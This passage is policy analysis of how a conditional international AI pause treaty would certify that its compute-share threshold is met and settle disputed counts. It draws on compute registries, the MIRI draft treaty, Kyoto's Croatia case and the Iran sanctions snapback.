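*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in several countries. Development would stop when a model proved too dangerous, however many states had joined, so the condition differs from a participation threshold. In the abstract, an international network of institutes has "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". In the detailed recommendations, however, states should ensure that development pauses if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. A state that disagreed could therefore delay, which the Security Council's members could not do after the IAEA reported on Iran.

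The institutes would also have a harder question to answer than the IAEA did. The British institute has said that its evaluations can't currently certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument that a model which can't perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that a model which can perform it isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. In doubtful cases, development would continue if the institutes had to prove that a model was dangerous, and stop if the developer had to prove that it was safe.

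A network of institutes would have trouble producing a finding that every country trusted. Each institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. The American institute, for example, might judge American models on behalf of everyone else. China has no official national institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work. The treaty would need to specify which of them could represent China and what would happen when two institutes disagreed.

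Proposals for ending a pause also involve expert judgement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would approve a relaxation of the limits once AI was safe enough. The parties could ask it for a broad forecast, such as how likely AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. Finke expects governments to resist this because they may disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much caution they justify. The alternative is to set narrower problems in advance, as mathematicians have done by publishing lists of problems with prizes for solving them.

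Even a narrow test can give the wrong impression. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found, within five days, strategies that worked in all ten. A council that certified the system after the first test would have been reporting mainly on how hard the testers had tried.

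Finke rates progress on safety as a highly accurate but only moderately verifiable condition for relaxing limits. By contrast, everyone can tell when a fixed time limit has expired, but its expiry is little evidence of whether AI is safe. Finke ranks accuracy first, preserving national sovereignty second and verifiability third.

That ranking makes sense for deciding whether to resume development, but verifiability should come first when deciding whether to start a pause. By then the parties have decided that a joint pause is worth having, and they need to know only whether enough others will stop with them. They can learn much of this from a finding that certain data centres are under monitoring, which requires no forecast about the future of AI.

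### The AGI panel and the UN panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to a commercial contract that required an independent expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified the claim (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

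OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want an early finding, and Microsoft had a financial reason to want a late one. With the panel, OpenAI at least no longer made the decision alone. But the panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI had declared it, and the announcement did not include the members' names or the test they would apply.

The arrangement lasted six months. Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's and Microsoft's statements about it on his blog. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Under new terms published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and OpenAI's revenue payments run to 2030, and neither needs an AGI declaration to end. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the new agreement removed the AGI clause.

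The companies had replaced an expert judgement with fixed dates. This is only weak evidence against expert panels, since The Decoder attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, and no AGI declaration seems to have reached the panel. But the dates gave both companies more certainty about what they would pay and receive.

The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and produce an annual report that does not prescribe policy. Their mandate would not let them inspect a data centre, require a government to submit figures, or issue a finding that started a pause. It also excludes military uses of AI, so they would have to leave out military data centres.

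The panel could still assess the published methods for estimating world compute, and negotiators could then choose between them. If governments wanted it to certify a total, they would have to give it a new mandate, access to data and a technical staff. Those changes would make it a different kind of body, and the parties might find it easier to create a new one for the purpose.

### What a compute registry would record

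A certifier needs a record of existing chips to count current compute. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. Under MIRI's draft, each party would list the location, type, quantity and interconnections of the AI chips in its covered clusters, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where available. It would update the registry at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, so that inspectors could watch the transfer.

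A broken or retired chip would stay in the registry until inspectors had certified its destruction. This would prevent a party from writing off chips it had hidden, but it would also overstate the usable compute of a party with many dead chips.

At recent growth rates, a factor of 3.3 a year, world capacity increases by about a third in ninety days. Suppose the latest figures give the participants 56% of the total. If their capacity has not changed since then but everyone else's has grown by a third, their real share is about 49%. This case is extreme, but a party that wanted the pause to begin could exploit a smaller discrepancy by choosing when to call for the count.

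Different filing dates cause a smaller problem. If A files on 1 March and sells 20,000 chips to B in April, and B files on 1 May, both registers include the same chips. Transfer notices would reveal the duplication. It would be safer still to have every party report its holdings as of the same day, as the IMO did with its year-end fleet figures.

The rules for the register also need protection from late changes. In MIRI's draft, the head of the new agency can immediately change the size of cluster that counts if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council extends it. If the limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, a country with a thousand uncounted pairs of eight-chip servers would have to register another 16,000 H100s. That might be a sensible safety measure, but it should not change a participation count already under way. The treaty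 could require each count to use the definitions in force on the date of its figures.

For similar reasons, the office that keeps the record should not also declare the result. A registry has to correct mistakes and add late entries constantly, while a declaration should happen once and have a clear legal effect. The registry office could close the record for a particular date and send a signed total to the depositary, who would compare it with the threshold. Later corrections would go into the register but would not automatically undo the declaration. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar separation for enforcement. Their global registry would not control exports itself, but governments could use its data to refuse licences to suspicious exporters.

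The agency in MIRI's draft treaty also could not certify the condition that brings the treaty into force, because the treaty itself creates the agency. The Iran deal could rely on the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. The signatories of the nuclear test-ban treaty set up a preparatory commission in 1996, which has built most of the treaty's monitoring network even though the treaty is still not in force. Signatories of a pause could likewise set up a provisional registry when they sign, with its own budget and a right to inspect.

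### Who should keep the record

National governments are the easiest certifiers to start with. A government can order companies to report their chips, punish them for lying, and include military data centres without revealing where they are. But national registers would cover only the countries that kept them, and each government would be reporting the number that determined its own influence over the pause. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each verify that the other's domestic enforcement was working.

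Chipmakers' records can cover countries that refuse to join. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a registry in which manufacturers would report how many advanced chips they made, the chips' specifications and where they sold them. Auditors would check the reports against factory logs, customs documents and buyers' records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, so those companies' sales would provide a further check on how many chips the manufacturers could have produced.

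These records are much weaker once a chip has been resold or smuggled, since they may show only the first buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could probably trace many of the chips that Epoch AI could not match to an owner, but that about a million, roughly 5% of the world's stock, might remain unaccounted for. That is enough to decide a close count.

Chipmakers aren't neutral either. A pause could cost them a lot of business, and they might report slowly if their figures were about to trigger one. They also answer to the governments of the countries where they operate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a working group could define which chips count. Its members would come from American and EU agencies and from what they list as the main chip-producing countries: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China would have good reason to reject a definition that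 its competitors had agreed on without it.

An intergovernmental agency would be the most independent of the three, though its member governments would still pay for it and choose its leaders. It could use serial numbers to compare national registers with chipmakers' sales records. If a chip appeared in the sales records but in no register, someone might have smuggled it, hidden it or sold it to a country outside the agreement. If it appeared in a register but not in the sales records, a party might have invented it to increase its weight in the count. Under MIRI's wording, "where available", owners of older chips could avoid this check by saying they had no identifiers to report.

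The agency would also need to look for data centres that nobody had declared. In MIRI's draft, a majority of the Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection, and the country must then allow access within 24 hours. But inspectors can make at most 20 such visits to a country each year, and the country must approve the team. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough to run about 100 H100s. With 20 visits, inspectors could follow up specific tips but not search a large country.

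The agency's main weakness is that it would hold a list of every declared AI data centre in the participating countries, which would be valuable to spies and to anyone planning an attack. MIRI's draft requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty and to protect commercial and state secrets. The agency could go further by publishing only national totals and letting only a few cleared staff read the site lists. Governments would then have to trust those staff, but that is still easier than trusting a rival's unaudited figure.

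The best arrangement for floating weights would therefore use all three: governments would file the registers, chipmakers would supply independent sales data, and an agency would reconcile the two and report a total. This large system would have to be built before a pause could start. A frozen table needs much less of that system on the day of the count, and a checklist needs inspectors but no current estimate of world compute. The table below compares what each certifier could do with the main kinds of trigger.

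| Trigger | Depositary | Expert body with inspectors | Compute registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratifications | Yes, from the documents | Not needed | Not needed |
| Share of a frozen table | Yes, from the documents and the table | Only to check the figures before the freeze | Only to supply the figures before the freeze |
| Share of current compute | Only with a total from someone else | Yes, if it can audit the parties and estimate outsiders' chips | Can supply the parties' total, but needs sales data for the rest of the world |
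| Completion of listed actions | Only with the inspectors' report | Yes, with access to every declared site | Can show that a party has filed, but not how it uses its chips |
| A broad judgement that AI is safe or dangerous | No | Can advise, but governments may well reject the answer | No |

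## How a disputed count could be settled

Governments may reject a count no matter who announces it. Suppose the certifying body declares that a pause has reached its threshold and credits state A with 20% of the world's compute. State B could object that A has only enough chips for 17%, and inspectors or sales records might resolve that dispute. B could also accept the number of chips but say that the treaty's attribution rule assigns some of them to another state. Recounting the chips wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the rule means. Or B could say that the body had no power to make the declaration, in which case nothing the body says about chips or rules is likely to change B's mind.

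### Expert review and adjustment under Kyoto

The parties to the Kyoto Protocol had a detailed procedure for disputes about figures. Each industrialised country filed a yearly inventory of its emissions, and a team of experts from other countries checked it. If an estimate was missing, or the country had not used the agreed methods, the team asked it to correct the problem. If the country didn't, the team calculated a replacement, called an adjustment. In a 2010 review published by the UNFCCC, a team adjusted several of Croatia's estimates for agriculture.

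Under Kyoto, an adjustment had to be conservative, meaning unfavourable to the country, so a country gained nothing by keeping poor records. The team leaned towards a low figure for the base year, because a high one would have raised the country's allowance, and towards a high figure for the years in which the target applied.

If the country rejected an adjustment, the Enforcement Branch of the protocol's Compliance Committee decided whether to apply it. The branch had ten members, who served as individuals and needed legal experience, according to UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the draft text put to governments in Montreal that December. If they could not all agree, a decision required three-quarters of the votes cast, including a majority of the members from Annex I countries and a majority of those from other countries, so neither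 group could outvote the other.

The normal timetable allowed 35 weeks: three for screening a complaint, ten for the country's written reply, four for a hearing, four for a preliminary finding, ten for a further reply and four for the final decision. Cases that affected a country's right to trade emission allowances followed a faster track.

A pause treaty could copy this sequence, but a conservative adjustment would have a different effect. Governments afraid of pausing alone would want the reviewers to count 17% for A if its records didn't support the full 20%. But if A regretted joining, it would have a reason to file bad records, since the lower figure might keep the total below the threshold. The reviewers would do better to replace a bad figure with their best independent estimate, perhaps from chipmakers' sales data, and to publish a range for the likely error.

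The screening test would also need to change. Kyoto's branch could dismiss a complaint as trivial. In an entry count with a two-thirds threshold, an error of half a percentage point is trivial if the participants hold 75%, but it could change the result if they hold 67%. The reviewers should therefore ask whether the complaint, if correct, would change the result.

### Croatia's extra 3.5 million tonnes

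In Croatia's dispute under Kyoto, nobody contested the figure for its 1990 emissions. Croatia was then part of Yugoslavia, which built its coal-fired power stations near the mines, all of them in other republics. Much of Croatia's electricity came from plants outside its territory, some of which it had helped to pay for. Its own greenhouse gas emissions that year were only 31.7 million tonnes. Croatia argued that a target based on this total would limit its electricity supply to what it had needed in 1974.

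In November 2006, the parties to the 1992 climate convention allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions figure. Croatia had not yet ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and it later said the decision had been a condition of ratifying. Its Kyoto target was 95% of its base-year emissions in each of five years, so the addition would have let it emit another 16.6 million tonnes over that period, an increase of about 11% on the 148.8 million tonnes it was eventually allowed.

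However, the decision referred only to Croatia's commitments under the convention and did not mention Kyoto. The EU supported the decision, but its delegation then said that Croatia could not use it for its Kyoto target. The team that reviewed Croatia's figures agreed, and in August 2009 the case went to the Enforcement Branch.

The branch rejected Croatia's addition on 26 November, by nine votes with one abstention. UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2009) explains that the protocol let some formerly communist countries choose a different base year but had no provision for adding tonnes to it. Although the same states belonged to both treaties, the convention's conference and the meeting of Kyoto's parties were separate bodies, so a decision by one did not automatically apply under the other treaty. The branch acknowledged that Kyoto's parties had never considered Croatia's circumstances and suggested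 that Croatia raise the matter with them. Meanwhile, it declared Croatia in non-compliance, suspended it from emissions trading and gave it three months to submit a plan for correcting its figures.

Croatia appealed in January 2010, complaining mainly of unequal treatment (UNFCCC, *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch*, 2010). The convention's conference had let Slovenia use 1986 as its base year and had let Iceland leave up to 1.6 million tonnes a year of industrial emissions out of its total. Nobody had asked Kyoto's parties to confirm either decision. The enforcement branch had answered that those cases were not before it and that neither country had added tonnes to a base year. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the conference could change the Kyoto accounts of Slovenia and Iceland but not Croatia's.

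Croatia also questioned the branch's independence. An alternate member who helped consider the preliminary finding had belonged to the EU delegation in 2006, although he is not listed among the members who adopted the finding. All three experts whom the branch invited as advisers had served on the team whose conclusions it was reviewing. Few people understand emissions accounting well enough to do this work, and a panel on AI chips would face the same shortage of experts. A treaty should therefore set rules on conflicts of interest before anyone knows whose figures will be disputed.

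Only the meeting of Kyoto's parties could hear the appeal. It could override the ruling by a three-quarters vote but would then have to send the case back to the branch. The parties had created a right of appeal without settling how to hear one, and they did not finish considering this appeal at their 2010 session. Instead, according to the UNFCCC, they asked the secretariat for a paper on the procedure and law that should govern appeals.

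Croatia's appeal was never decided, because its government resolved in June 2011 to withdraw it, according to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011). The government's letter gave no reason, though Croatia was about to finish negotiating its entry into the EU. In December it accepted the review team's figures. The enforcement branch restored Croatia's trading rights on 8 February 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012), more than 29 months after the case began.

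The branch took only 91 days to rule, and the appeal and Croatia's return to compliance took up the rest of the time. The delay did little harm to other countries because the ruling stood in the meantime. Croatia could not trade, which gave it a reason to settle, and everyone else could carry on under a protocol that was already in force. If a disputed count decides whether a treaty is in force at all, the drafters need to include a rule for what applies until the dispute is settled.

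The case also shows why a pause treaty should specify who may change a weight. If a summit declaration or a UN resolution credited a state with extra compute, the parties could have the same argument about whether that credit applied to the count.

### Two attempts to restore sanctions on Iran

Croatia disagreed with the branch's ruling, but it used the official procedure and eventually complied. Governments have twice disagreed about whether UN sanctions on Iran had returned, and no one was responsible for settling the question.

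The resolution that relied on nuclear inspectors to certify Iran's first steps also allowed the sanctions to return. Any state taking part in the nuclear deal could notify the Security Council that it believed Iran was seriously breaching its commitments. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. The complaining state did not have to prove its case. This avoided a long argument about what Iran had done but left room to dispute who was entitled to complain.

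The United States had left the deal in May 2018. In August 2020 it notified the Council anyway, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, saying that a state could not leave the deal and keep the rights of a participant. The Council's president said he was not in a position to act, and the Council held no vote on continuing the relief. After the thirty days, the United States declared that the sanctions had returned. The UN Secretary-General replied that he would take no action because it was uncertain whether the process had ever begun. Most governments carried on as before, and a new American administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

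France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal, so they had a much stronger claim when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. This time the Council voted, with four members supporting continued relief, nine opposing it and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also received four votes. At the end of September, the three European governments announced that the sanctions had returned, and the EU restored its own. Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. In October they joined Iran in declaring that the whole resolution had expired.

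In 2020 one government claimed a legal change that almost nobody else recognised. In 2025 a larger group recognised such a change, but two permanent members of the Security Council did not. The lifting of sanctions in 2016 avoided this problem because the governments had agreed in advance whose report would count.

Governments can tolerate disagreement over whether sanctions apply, because those that think they do can enforce them while the others keep trading. If the participants in a pause disagreed about the count, those that accepted it would stop training while the others continued, which is what the threshold was meant to prevent. More probably, governments would expect this split and none of them would stop.

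A treaty can reduce this risk by letting the body that hears disputes also rule on its own powers, as the International Court of Justice can rule on its own jurisdiction. A major power could still ignore the ruling, but it could no longer claim that its reading of the text was as valid as any other.

### The MIRI draft's dispute procedure

MIRI's draft treaty has a much faster procedure than Kyoto's. Any party can raise a concern about how another is carrying out the treaty, including about an ambiguous situation. The complaining party notifies the other, the head of the new agency and the Executive Council. The other party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the clarification doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to help adjudicate and request a challenge inspection. The Council can also hold closed technical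 sessions and ask the agency's staff for more documents.

Five days is a reasonable time to explain why a data centre suddenly used more electricity. It is very short for checking every chip a country owns, though the country might at least be able to identify the disputed sites. A bigger problem is that the draft sets no deadline for the Council's answer. When the Council considers changes to technical definitions, it must try to reach consensus and vote if it hasn't done so within 24 hours. The drafters could set a longer but equally firm limit for disputes.

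The procedure was written for disputes about implementation, and some of it would not suit a disputed count. A party can use it only against another party, but an error in the world total might come from a country that never joined. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make a party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend action under the article that permits the use of force. None of these would correct a wrong percentage, so the Council would need a simpler power to replace one figure with another and announce the new total.

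The Council, like the rest of the agency, would not exist until the treaty was in force, which is too late to settle a dispute over the entry count. Signatories could appoint a small disputes panel when they sign and agree that its powers begin at once. The panel would need staff, money and access to the figures, and the text would have to name replacements in case a member resigned or had a conflict of interest.

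Without such a panel, governments would have to improvise, which usually takes longer. The Soviet naval infantry dispute lasted almost seven months, the International Court of Justice took more than a year to advise on the shipping committee, and the Basel parties chose their denominator seven years after their secretariat first asked the UN's lawyers about it.

### A coalition at 67 per cent

Suppose the threshold is two-thirds of current world compute, and the certifying body declares that ratifying states hold 67%. A rival government says that one member's figure is too high by three points of the world total. The coalition has only a third of a point to spare, so it would fall below the threshold if the challenge succeeded.

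The effect of a miscount depends on whether the disputed chips belong to a state outside the coalition or never existed. Say the coalition claims 67 units out of a world total of 100. If an outside state owns three of those units, the coalition's real share is 64%. If the three units never existed, the world total falls to 97 and the coalition's share is 66.0%. Both shares are below the two-thirds threshold. The declaration would still be correct with an error of up to one unit if the chips never existed, but only up to a third of a unit if an outsider owned them.

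The treaty could let the pause begin provisionally while the panel considers the challenge, or suspend the declaration until the panel rules. Or it could avoid the question by letting nobody declare the threshold met until the coalition is three percentage points above it. The table assumes that the panel takes 13 weeks, as the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch did with Croatia, and that if the challenge is right, an outsider owns the disputed chips.

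| Rule | If the challenge is wrong and the share is 67% | If the challenge is right and the share is 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional declaration | The pause starts on time | Members stop for up to 13 weeks, then may resume |
| Suspended declaration | The pause starts 13 weeks late | Nobody stops |
| Three-point margin | No pause until the coalition gains 2.7 points | No pause |

Suspending the declaration during a dispute would invite abuse. A member with second thoughts could gain three months by challenging an ally's inventory, and someone could file another complaint once the panel dismissed the first. World capacity could also grow by about a third in those 13 weeks, so the panel would have to judge the count by the figures for its original date. Otherwise, the dispute might become irrelevant before the ruling.

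A provisional start removes most of the incentive to bring a weak challenge, because the pause begins anyway. But a certifying body that wanted the pause to start could announce a count of 67% with little evidence and leave others to disprove it. Some governments might refuse to sign a treaty under which an unconfirmed count could stop their companies' work.

A margin works well if it is larger than the likely error. A margin of one percentage point would have prevented the premature excitement over the ballast water convention in 2015. It would have delayed reaching the threshold by about five weeks the following year, when Finland brought the total to just over 35% in September and Panama, with a much larger fleet, joined in October. In the example, a new member with 3% of world compute would raise the coalition to 70%. Even if the coalition then lost the whole dispute over the chips, it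 would still hold at least 67%.

However, a fixed margin only moves the threshold. A coalition with 69.8% would face the same dispute about whether it had really reached 69.7%. Adding three points also lowers the share needed to block the pause alone from a third to 30.3%. Three points may not be enough, since China's share differs by eight points between the low and high smuggling estimates. A margin of eight points would give a veto to anyone with more than about a quarter of the world's compute.

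A margin could instead depend on which challenges are still open. If the coalition would pass even if it lost all of them, the pause would begin without waiting for the panel. This rule doesn't penalise a coalition whose figures nobody disputes, but it encourages opponents to exaggerate. Each challenger should therefore have to file evidence for the size of the error it alleges, and the panel should reject any part that the evidence could not support.

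### Stopping too soon or waiting too long

Choosing between a provisional and a suspended declaration means deciding which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the chance that the challenge is right, *A* the cost of pausing wrongly while the panel works, and *D* the cost of delaying a valid pause for the same time. A provisional start has the lower expected cost if *pA* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, or

*p* < *D* / (*A* + *D*)

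If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the pause should start unless the challenge is more likely right than wrong. If delay is twice as harmful as a mistaken start, the pause should start unless the challenge has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Nobody can measure *A* and *D* precisely, and governments would disagree about them, but the formula shows why the panel should make a quick first assessment of the evidence.

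Wrongly starting the pause is easier to reverse than wrongly delaying it, which favours starting while the panel reviews the count. A company that stops a training run loses time and money, but it can save its progress and resume if the panel rules that the pause was invalid. If the panel wrongly delays the pause, companies may use those weeks to finish models that the treaty would have prevented, and a later ruling can't undo what they have learned. However, governments that stopped their companies because of a false count might not trust the next one, and the coalition might never reach the threshold again.

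Gan's two-country model gives some idea of what a leader risks by pausing wrongly. In the model, the follower needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, so a wrongful 13-week pause would shrink the lead without ending it. A follower with equal compute would need only 4.4 months, and the same pause would use up about three of them. A provisional start is therefore much more dangerous for a leader with a close rival outside the coalition.

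The model mainly covers a pause that both countries have already agreed to. Their capabilities stay frozen but their chip stocks keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. Gan estimates that the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 10.25 months after half a year, 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two years. If the decline is roughly even over the first half year, a 13-week dispute during a provisional pause would shorten the leader's time to respond to cheating by a little under a month.

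A long dispute would be more serious. As the response time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and in Gan's main example, after month 18.9 the cost of monitoring exceeds what they gain from cooperating. A dispute as long as Croatia's would outlast the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would move that point to month 31.8, while compute that doubled every three months instead of every six would bring it forward to month 10.9.

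In the same paper, Gan's baseline is an unrestrained race that takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The last three months account for half of the progress and three-quarters of the risk of catastrophe, measured as cumulative hazard. Thirteen weeks of wrongful delay would therefore matter relatively little at the beginning but could be disastrous near the end. Gan assumed that distribution of risk, so the baseline can't be used to determine when a real delay would become dangerous, but it does illustrate why the length of a dispute is a poor measure of the harm it could cause.

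The model cannot be used to choose the rule for a disputed count, because it has only two countries, no participation threshold, and monitors that never report a violation that did not happen. It leaves out errors such as a certifying body announcing a share of 67% when the real share was 64%.

### Settling disputes during the waiting period

Drafters may be able to avoid choosing between a provisional and a suspended start by requiring the panel to rule before the obligations begin. Most treaties already have a waiting period before that point, such as Kyoto's 90 days or the 60 in Miotti's draft. A challenge settled within that period would neither stop anyone's training early nor postpone the pause.

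A 60-day period could give governments a week to file challenges, the state concerned five days to answer, the panel 30 days to rule and companies the remaining 18 days to prepare. Thirty days is tight but not unrealistic for a question about figures. In the ballast water dispute, the data company took about a month to verify enough of the world's fleet to show that the convention had fallen short of its threshold. But it had existing ship registers to start from, so the compute figures would have to be similarly well organized before the count. Disputes about definitions should take less time, because the panel could decide most of them from the text and written arguments.

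The panel should have to hear all challenges together. Otherwise a government could save its best objection until day 59. After the filing week, errors could still be corrected in the register, but they would not reopen the declaration unless someone had deliberately falsified the data.

The treaty also needs a default in case the panel misses its deadline. If a missed deadline made the declaration lapse, a government could block the pause by withholding documents or keeping its preferred panel member away from the vote. A better default would be for the pause to begin on the appointed day, with the panel still able to cancel it for a short, fixed time afterwards. Governments most afraid of pausing alone might accept this more readily if it applied only when the coalition exceeded the threshold by a stated margin.
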